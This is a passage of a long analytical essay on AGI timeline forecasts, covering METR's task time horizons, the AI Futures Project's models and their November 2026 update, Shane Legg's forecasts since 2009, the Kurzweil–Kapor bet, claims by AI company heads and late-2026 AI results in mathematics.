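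### METR's time horizon

A forecaster can avoid the comparison with brains by measuring what AI systems actually do. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

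P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When t = h, P is 0.5. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, it was about a fifth as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than a regular employee would.

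In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and METR found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length now doubles every 3.6 months. The two horizons fit that rate, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings and the measurements were twenty months apart.

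In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest AI task horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours and called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old task set had few long tasks, and of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

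The effect of these errors on forecasts depends on whether they change the level of the horizon or its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or only about five months of progress at the recent pace. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

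In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) identifies a more serious problem for the trend. He examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range shortly before 2025, so a trend line that includes those years overstates how fast they were improving. This effect can't explain the growth since March 2025, which all happened above 30 minutes.

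### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has used METR's measurements to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. A leading AI company with such a system would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters have to estimate what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo's median guess was three work-years at 80% success in December 2025, and he had lowered it to one work-year by April 2026.

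A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times METR's latest horizon of 40 hours, so reaching it would take log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. If 40 hours is the horizon at 50% success, METR's usual headline figure, the 80% horizon might be about 8 hours, provided GPT-5's ratio between the two still holds. The table shows both starting points, counting from November 2026.

| Start | Target | Doublings | One every 4 months | One every 5.5 months |
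|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 work-year | 5.6 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| 40 hours | 3 work-years | 7.2 | April 2029 | March 2030 |
| 8 hours | 1 work-year | 8.0 | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| 8 hours | 3 work-years | 9.6 | January 2030 | April 2031 |

Tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, so a forecaster whose estimate of it is off by a factor of three can still be within nine months of the right date. The date in the last row would be as late as 2037 only if the horizon doubled about once every 13 months, far more slowly than METR has ever measured. These calculations assume that some finite horizon is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it may not be, since an AI might finish very long benchmark tasks and still be unable to replace a team of engineers.

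The table also leaves out feedback. As AI does more of the work of AI research, each doubling should take less time than the one before. But the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power to slow around 2029, because investment can't keep rising at the present rate.

Feedback makes the dates hard to pin down, and it was the main target of the best-known criticism of the project's early work. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with a forecast of the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. In one version of that model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

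T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months,

which never exceeds 10T however large n is. With T = 4, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that the answer then depends very little on what AI can do today. A calculation with today's target of one work-year shows the problem:

| Horizon now | Doublings to one work-year | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
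|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1 minute | 16.9 | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 22.8 | 91 months | 36 months |

On this curve, an AI that can do only one-second tasks would be a year and a half behind one that can do a week's work. Probably no one would accept this forecast if they saw it for the one-second system alone.

Eli Lifland, who built the model, replied that the starting point did matter, because the medians in titotal's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035 for different starting horizons. The most likely years all fell around 2027 and 2028, but Lifland thought this reasonable given the slowdown expected from 2029. Lifland also agreed to make some changes and challenged critics to produce a better forecast.

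Titotal was right about the accelerating curve, but the full forecast mixed it with slower curves, as Lifland pointed out. In July 2025 Lifland moved the median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2031 to 2033, partly because the criticism led to corrections to the model.

The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025. In the new model, the time horizon depends on "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. This brings back two of Cotra's quantities. The horizon grows more slowly if companies stop buying chips and faster if AI helps researchers find better algorithms.

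After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Taste matters because a company with unlimited coding labour would still be short of computers to run experiments on. Once AI has this ability too, the model counts it as a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

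### Coding speedup and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were unhappy with relying on time horizons alone, because forecasters who agreed about the data still disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards. This disagreement could change the date by years. They added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

The method they prefer starts from coding speedup, the factor by which AI makes a company's engineers faster. A factor of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup was currently 2, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

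The present speedup is the hardest input to agree on. In a survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average. A METR study earlier in the year found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought that this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the date depends on whom we believe:

| Present speedup | Date of the Automated Coder |
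|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | September 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (METR, upper figure) | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (METR, lower figure) | April 2030 |

Staff may well exaggerate how much faster they work, but if they exaggerate by the same amount each time, the growth rate is unaffected. Their answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the speedup minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to three and a half months because a model unusually far ahead of the trend had come out just before the second survey. Kokotajlo settled on five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

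Experiments may eventually replace such surveys. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The experiment was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI, so it is better evidence of how quickly the speedup is growing than of how large it is.

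The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI company's sales. So far they have grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. Lifland and colleagues expect slower growth from here, and they have to guess how much a company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected with coding, since a company can also earn more by cutting its prices or using more of its computers to serve customers.

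All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which Lifland and colleagues took as a sign that the forecast was robust. I give this agreement less weight than they do, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors also concede that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

Their overall forecasts in August differed far more than the three methods did:

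| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, ran it and got nearly a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, but lowered this to 80% to allow for unknown obstacles. The lower estimate implies almost a one in five chance that even coding will still need people in 2037.

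### How the medians moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about one possible future. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when work on it began but had moved to 2028 by the time it came out, and his co-authors' medians were also later than 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

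The following medians are for three milestones. TED-AI ("top-expert-dominating AI") is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | end of 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
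| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Model's website at first displayed results from Lifland's inputs, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's. The Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post, which were among the newspapers that confused the old modal year with the new medians, also attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo. This made the change in Kokotajlo's view look larger than it was. A fair comparison has to use the same person, milestone and statistic.

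*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the reversal in April. New models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three work-years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Starting from the longest 80% horizon at the time, 1.5 hours, and assuming no feedback, Kokotajlo's old inputs give a date of October 2031 and his new ones give September 2029. About 18 months of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time, for which METR had data, and 6 months from the shorter required horizon, which he based on his impression of Opus 4.6.

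The project could also check its own earlier forecasts, because *AI 2027* had made dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the story. They later raised this figure to about 75%. At 65%, the period between full coding automation and superintelligence, which the story fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This is a better test than most AI forecasters have faced, but it covers only the early part of the story, before the predicted runaway progress.

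### The update of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later the AI Futures Project released the "Q3.5 Timelines Update", in which Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

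The new forecast starts from METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times requires making staff much more than 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, and faster staff don't give a company more computers to run them on.

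They had not expected this. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. They therefore compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
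| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Research speedup per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in speedups that staff report | mid-2028 |

February 2027 should get the least weight. Lifland and colleagues ran the model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The model had given this less than a 4% chance, so the result rests on its most extreme runs. A model that gives so low a probability to something that then happens may be wrong in ways that selecting among its runs can't fix. The estimate of 1.7 is also uncertain. METR's range for the overall speedup is 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 if its share is 80%, calculated as for the 1.7 estimate. The simpler methods are less sensitive to this number, though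 most of them rely on data from the same company.

Outsiders cannot check much of that data. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, and they reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had failed. There is not enough public evidence to determine whether the date is 2027 or several years later.

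Some readers who take the METR report seriously have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings but later grew more doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argues that much of Anthropic's progress may come from having more computers for experiments, in which case AI would account for less of the speedup.

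*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Both gaps are a little over five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the horizons on the companies' own work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. A fixed lag would only delay the forecasts by that much, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing more slowly than the forecasts predict, so the delay would keep increasing.

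Some of the difference may arise because METR's benchmark tasks have answers that a computer can check, while research often depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI for the November update, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In August, Halstead had cited early results from another group in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers in research taste, but those tasks had checkable answers. A superhuman AI researcher would also need taste on tasks that depend on judgement.

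A superhuman AI researcher would still not be a thinking machine in the general sense. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further stage of the same research, so Lifland and colleagues could give it a 35–65% chance before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for general AI often grant that research will be automated early, but expect a delay afterwards, when AI has to learn work for which little data exists. They could accept every date in the table for the superhuman AI researcher and still think 2037 is too early for a program that can do everything a human expert can.

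## Dates named by individual researchers and company heads

Many of the dates people quote for AGI are individual judgements rather than the results of a model or survey. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has the longest public record of such forecasts. He has attached probabilities to his forecast since 2009, so we can see which parts of it have changed.

### Shane Legg's forecast since 2009

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the year before he helped found DeepMind, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years his point forecast for "roughly human level AGI" had been 2025. When he expressed his beliefs as a probability distribution, 2025 was the mode. The mean was later, at 2028, because he also thought AGI might arrive in the 2030s. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036, and predicted that when AGI did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

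Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second by 2020, which happened in 2022, and 10^20 before 2030. A hundred thousand H100 chips reach 10^20 at low precision, and companies were building clusters of that size by 2024. Legg concluded that computing power would probably not hold AGI back and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He thought neuroscientists already understood fairly well how the brain learns from reward, but would not understand the cortex for years. He guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill the cortex's role within ten years. His timing was good, though none of the methods he listed became the basis of today's language models.

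In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that the sample was probably biased. Shulman then named an expert in both fields, Josh Tenenbaum, who strongly disagreed. Legg's later answers suggest that the window was too narrow.

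At the end of 2011 Legg said that his forecast was unchanged and described it as a log-normal curve with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. A log-normal curve rises quickly and has a long tail on the late side. If we measure all three in years from the same starting point, its median, mode and mean obey

median³ = mode × mean².

Counting from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18, so the median is the cube root of 15 × 18², or about 17 years, which means an even chance by about the start of 2027. The curve gives a little over 60% by the end of 2028 and about 92% by the end of 2037. The shortest period containing 90% of the probability runs from 2018 to 2037, close to the one he stated in 2009.

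| When | What Legg forecast | Dates and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011 interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Log-normal, mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
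| 2023, as reported | AGI | 80% before 2037 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

Legg therefore gave 2028 first as a mean and later as a median. That difference is small, but his 90% date moved much further, from about 2036 on his own curve to 2050 in the 2011 interview.

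The 80% figure for 2037 remains second-hand, since Legg does not give it in his 2023 interviews with TIME or the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It is at least compatible with his other answers, as it falls between two estimates for that year. A straight line between his 2011 figures of 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050 gives about 66% by 2037, and the log-normal curve gives 92%.

### What a constant date hides

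Legg repeated his 50% for 2028 in December 2025, on Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast whose host praised his consistency. But somebody who holds to the same curve should lower the probability for a fixed date as the years pass without the event. Legg's old curve gave about 44% by the end of 2025 and 63% by the end of 2028. He said that AGI had not arrived by December 2025, so the chance of its arriving in the next three years should have been

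(0.63 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 34%.

By staying at 50%, Legg became more optimistic than his original forecast implied. Language models gave him good reason for this, so the unchanged date does not mean he had learned nothing in sixteen years.

Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November Legg put the chance above 50% and offered 65% as a provisional estimate. That left thirteen months before 2028. On the old curve, the chance of AGI arriving in those months, given that it hadn't already arrived, is about 14%.

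In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg traces these dates to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades. That growth would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use more of both, and better algorithms would attract more investment. Legg worked out that in the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI. Developers can now train models on that much data, but it is still a guess that this will lead to AGI, and Legg told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised to reach 2029 without it.

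Legg made one intermediate prediction that we can check. In 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, sound processing, movement and language for itself. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022. It could caption images, hold a simple conversation and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg's date was about three years too early, or slightly more if the system must also process sound.

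### Minimal and full AGI

On the 2025 podcast, Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Full AGI can do everything human cognition can, including what only exceptional people manage, such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Legg gave no probability for those years, saying only that he thought full AGI would arrive within a decade.

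Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The machine first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform, and it fails the test if it fails any one of them. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. The team is allowed to examine the machine's inner workings. If the team finds no such task, Legg would accept that the machine is AGI for practical purposes.

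In December 2025, he thought AI systems still failed in ways that would be surprising in a person. They were poor at learning a new job over weeks. They could recognise two cars in a picture but might misjudge which was bigger when one was further away, and they had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram.

The "minimal" test is stricter than it sounds. If it had 3,000 tasks and a person had a 99.9% chance of passing each one, their chance of passing them all would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Legg set a low bar because he didn't want to exclude ordinary people from having general intelligence, so the testers would have to allow a machine occasional failures.

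It is less clear whether the definition has stayed the same since 2009. "Roughly human level" could have meant a typical person or the whole range of human ability, and in the 2011 interview Legg called "human level" a rather vague term. He now attaches 2028 only to the easier of two milestones, so a critic could suspect him of weakening the definition to keep the date. He had already given Patel nearly the same definition in 2023, along with a simpler version of the test, so he did not invent the easier milestone when 2028 was two years away. His published answers from before 2023 don't contain enough detail to show whether he changed the definition earlier.

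Even with this gap, Legg's forecast is much more informative than "2028" or "2037" alone, because it includes how likely he thinks AGI is, what he thinks could prevent it, and roughly what he would accept as AGI. If minimal AGI has not arrived by 2029, that will count against his forecast, but only mildly, because he always allowed for that possibility.

Legg says that when he questions people whose dates differ from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. He feels partly responsible for the differing definitions. He suggested the term to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s as a name for a field of study, and others began asking when "AGI" would arrive before he had defined it.

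### Dates that lack a probability or a definition

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He had published the same prediction in 1960, also counting from the present, so his deadline was either 1980 or 1985, depending on the book.

Simon named a clear event. "Any work" is close to what Grace and colleagues later asked about in their surveys, and nobody disputes that he was wrong. But he gave no probability, so we can't tell how wrong he was. The miss counts heavily against his judgement if he was certain, but only a little if he privately thought the chance was 55%.

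In the October 2026 *State of AI Report*, Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without giving a probability or defining AGI. The missing definition matters more, because the prediction's chances depend on which of Legg's two milestones Benaich means. Legg thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not before 2028, while his answers suggest the early 2030s for full AGI.

Goertzel gave the most exact date, 8 December 2026, which is only days away at the time of writing. He named it at a 2018 conference in Prague, in a quick round of guesses that the participants treated mostly as entertainment. He said that would be his sixtieth birthday and that he would delay human-level AI until then to have a great party. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, which reprints the answers, warns that some were jokes. Goertzel's serious answer at the same conference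 was "less than ten years", meaning by 2028.

Other guesses from that round were less precise but more informative, because they showed how unsure the forecasters were. Kenneth Stanley, then at Uber's AI laboratory, said between 20 and 2,000 years. Marek Rosa, who runs the company GoodAI, said he had no idea but would choose ten years if he had to, because anything can happen in ten years. In a list of predicted dates, his answer would appear as "2028" without his reason, which shows that the number means almost nothing.

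### Kurzweil's 2029 and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computers would pass Turing tests by 2029. He estimated the brain's capacity at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10^16, and expected a $1,000 computer to match this around 2020. A graphics card at about that price in 2020 could do roughly 10^14 low-precision operations per second, which fell short of his estimate by a factor of a hundred or more. His date for the test has held up better than his forecast for $1,000 computers, partly because companies spent far more than that on each computer.

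In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass their version of the Turing test before the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Their test uses three judges and four candidates, one computer and three humans. Each judge interviews every candidate by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews altogether. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human or machine and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

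- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three humans.

Luck plays a large part in the ranking, as it does in Samotsvety's version of the test. Without ties, a computer that nobody could tell from a person would miss the top two, and so fail, half the time. Ties improve its chances somewhat. The five-minute tests by Jones and Bergen, where GPT-4.5 did better than real people, were far less demanding.

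Kapor mainly argued that people understand the world through their bodies and emotions, and that long questioning would expose a machine that lacked them. Kurzweil thought that brain scans would let engineers copy the brain's methods. Language models got much of their ability from text instead, so Kurzweil could win the bet despite being wrong about how machines would gain that ability.

Kurzweil attached no probability to 2029, but he accepted an even bet on it, which suggests that he put it above 50%. The bet is a better forecast than most because a third party could judge who won. It adds little support to Legg's 2028, because Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil. Their dates are close partly because they rest on the same argument.

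### Demis Hassabis and other company heads

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has estimated on several occasions how far away AGI is. The last column of the table shows the dates these estimates imply.

| When | Time to AGI | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By about 2033 |
| Autumn 2024 | As soon as ten years | 2034 at the earliest |
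| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

His first answer is from Fortune (2023) and his March 2025 answer is from a later Fortune article. Kanchwala (2026) reports his latest in *'It's Soon'*. Between the last two answers, the far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in less than two years. But his January 2025 answer was nearly the same as his latest, and by March he was back to five to ten years. Some of this variation probably comes from how he phrased his answer each time.

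In 2023, Hassabis's forecast for AGI was "maybe within a decade", and in March 2025, almost two years later, it was "five to ten years". These answers fit quite well with a common suspicion that company heads always forecast AGI at the same distance, close enough to excite investors but too far off to test. His latest forecast doesn't fit, because it will be plainly wrong if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029.

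Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI. He is therefore now more optimistic than Legg, his co-founder, who in December 2025 expected full AGI in the early 2030s. Hassabis has also proposed an Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

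The year 1911 is a good choice because the necessary ideas and evidence were available and judges would know the right answer. Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Today's models are unsuitable for the test because their training data includes general relativity. A new model would need training data free of anything written later, including modern editions and misdated scans. There is also much less text from before 1911, so a system might fail for lack of data even if the same design, trained on everything, could make discoveries of that kind.

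Passing the test would show one very rare ability. A system might rediscover general relativity and still misjudge which of two cars was bigger. If so, it would not even be minimal AGI by Legg's definition. Almost every human would fail the test. It makes sense as one part of a check for full AGI but could not replace Legg's broad collection of tasks.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that scores well-known predictions, marks this one as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Musk gave no figure for "probably", so it could mean 55% or 95%.

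Company heads such as Hassabis and Musk see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power their companies have ordered. This inside knowledge should help them most with forecasts of a year or two. It helps much less with an AGI date several years away, which depends heavily on obstacles that nobody has met yet.

Company heads also profit from early dates, which attract investors, customers and staff. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Both were talking about a new model from OpenAI, which is one of Nvidia's main customers. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, which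 describes AGI as close, opened an institute the same month to study what should follow it. Legg works at Google DeepMind but gave minimal AGI only a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Legg had no company when he published his dates, so commercial interest cannot explain how he first arrived at them. According to TIME, he took the forecast seriously enough to return to university and begin a doctorate in 2003. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, so founders would tend to give early dates even if they were all honest. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that AGI will arrive soon.

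Agreement from people outside the companies is stronger evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had thought Legg's forecast was crazy. In 2023 both changed their minds and gave 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. Hinton had just left Google, and both men were warning about the dangers of AI, so neither was trying to sell it. The estimate of 2037 is well within their range, in its later half.

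## Whether the AI systems of 2026 already meet the criteria

Hinton and Bengio moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 because of what language models could already do. The models of late 2026 can do far more, and some researchers think AGI already exists. Whether they are right depends on what the models can do and which of the many definitions of AGI is used.

### Proofs, new games and long tasks

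The strongest evidence for AGI comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025, when the most in any year was four. Most of the solutions came from AI systems and from people relying heavily on them. AI's success does not come mainly from finding counterexamples, which a fast machine can search for by trial and error. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

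Many of the solutions came out on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved, and puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them, a very high rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve.

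The results vary in originality. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Another October paper proved a result that number theorists had long wanted, though it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

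That paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It says that certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a strip. OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer eighth on either side. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's Claude models. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

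METR's November measurements provide similar evidence for software. The best agents can finish tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. A computer can check the results of most of these tasks, as it can with proofs. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", which would include a good deal of AI research.

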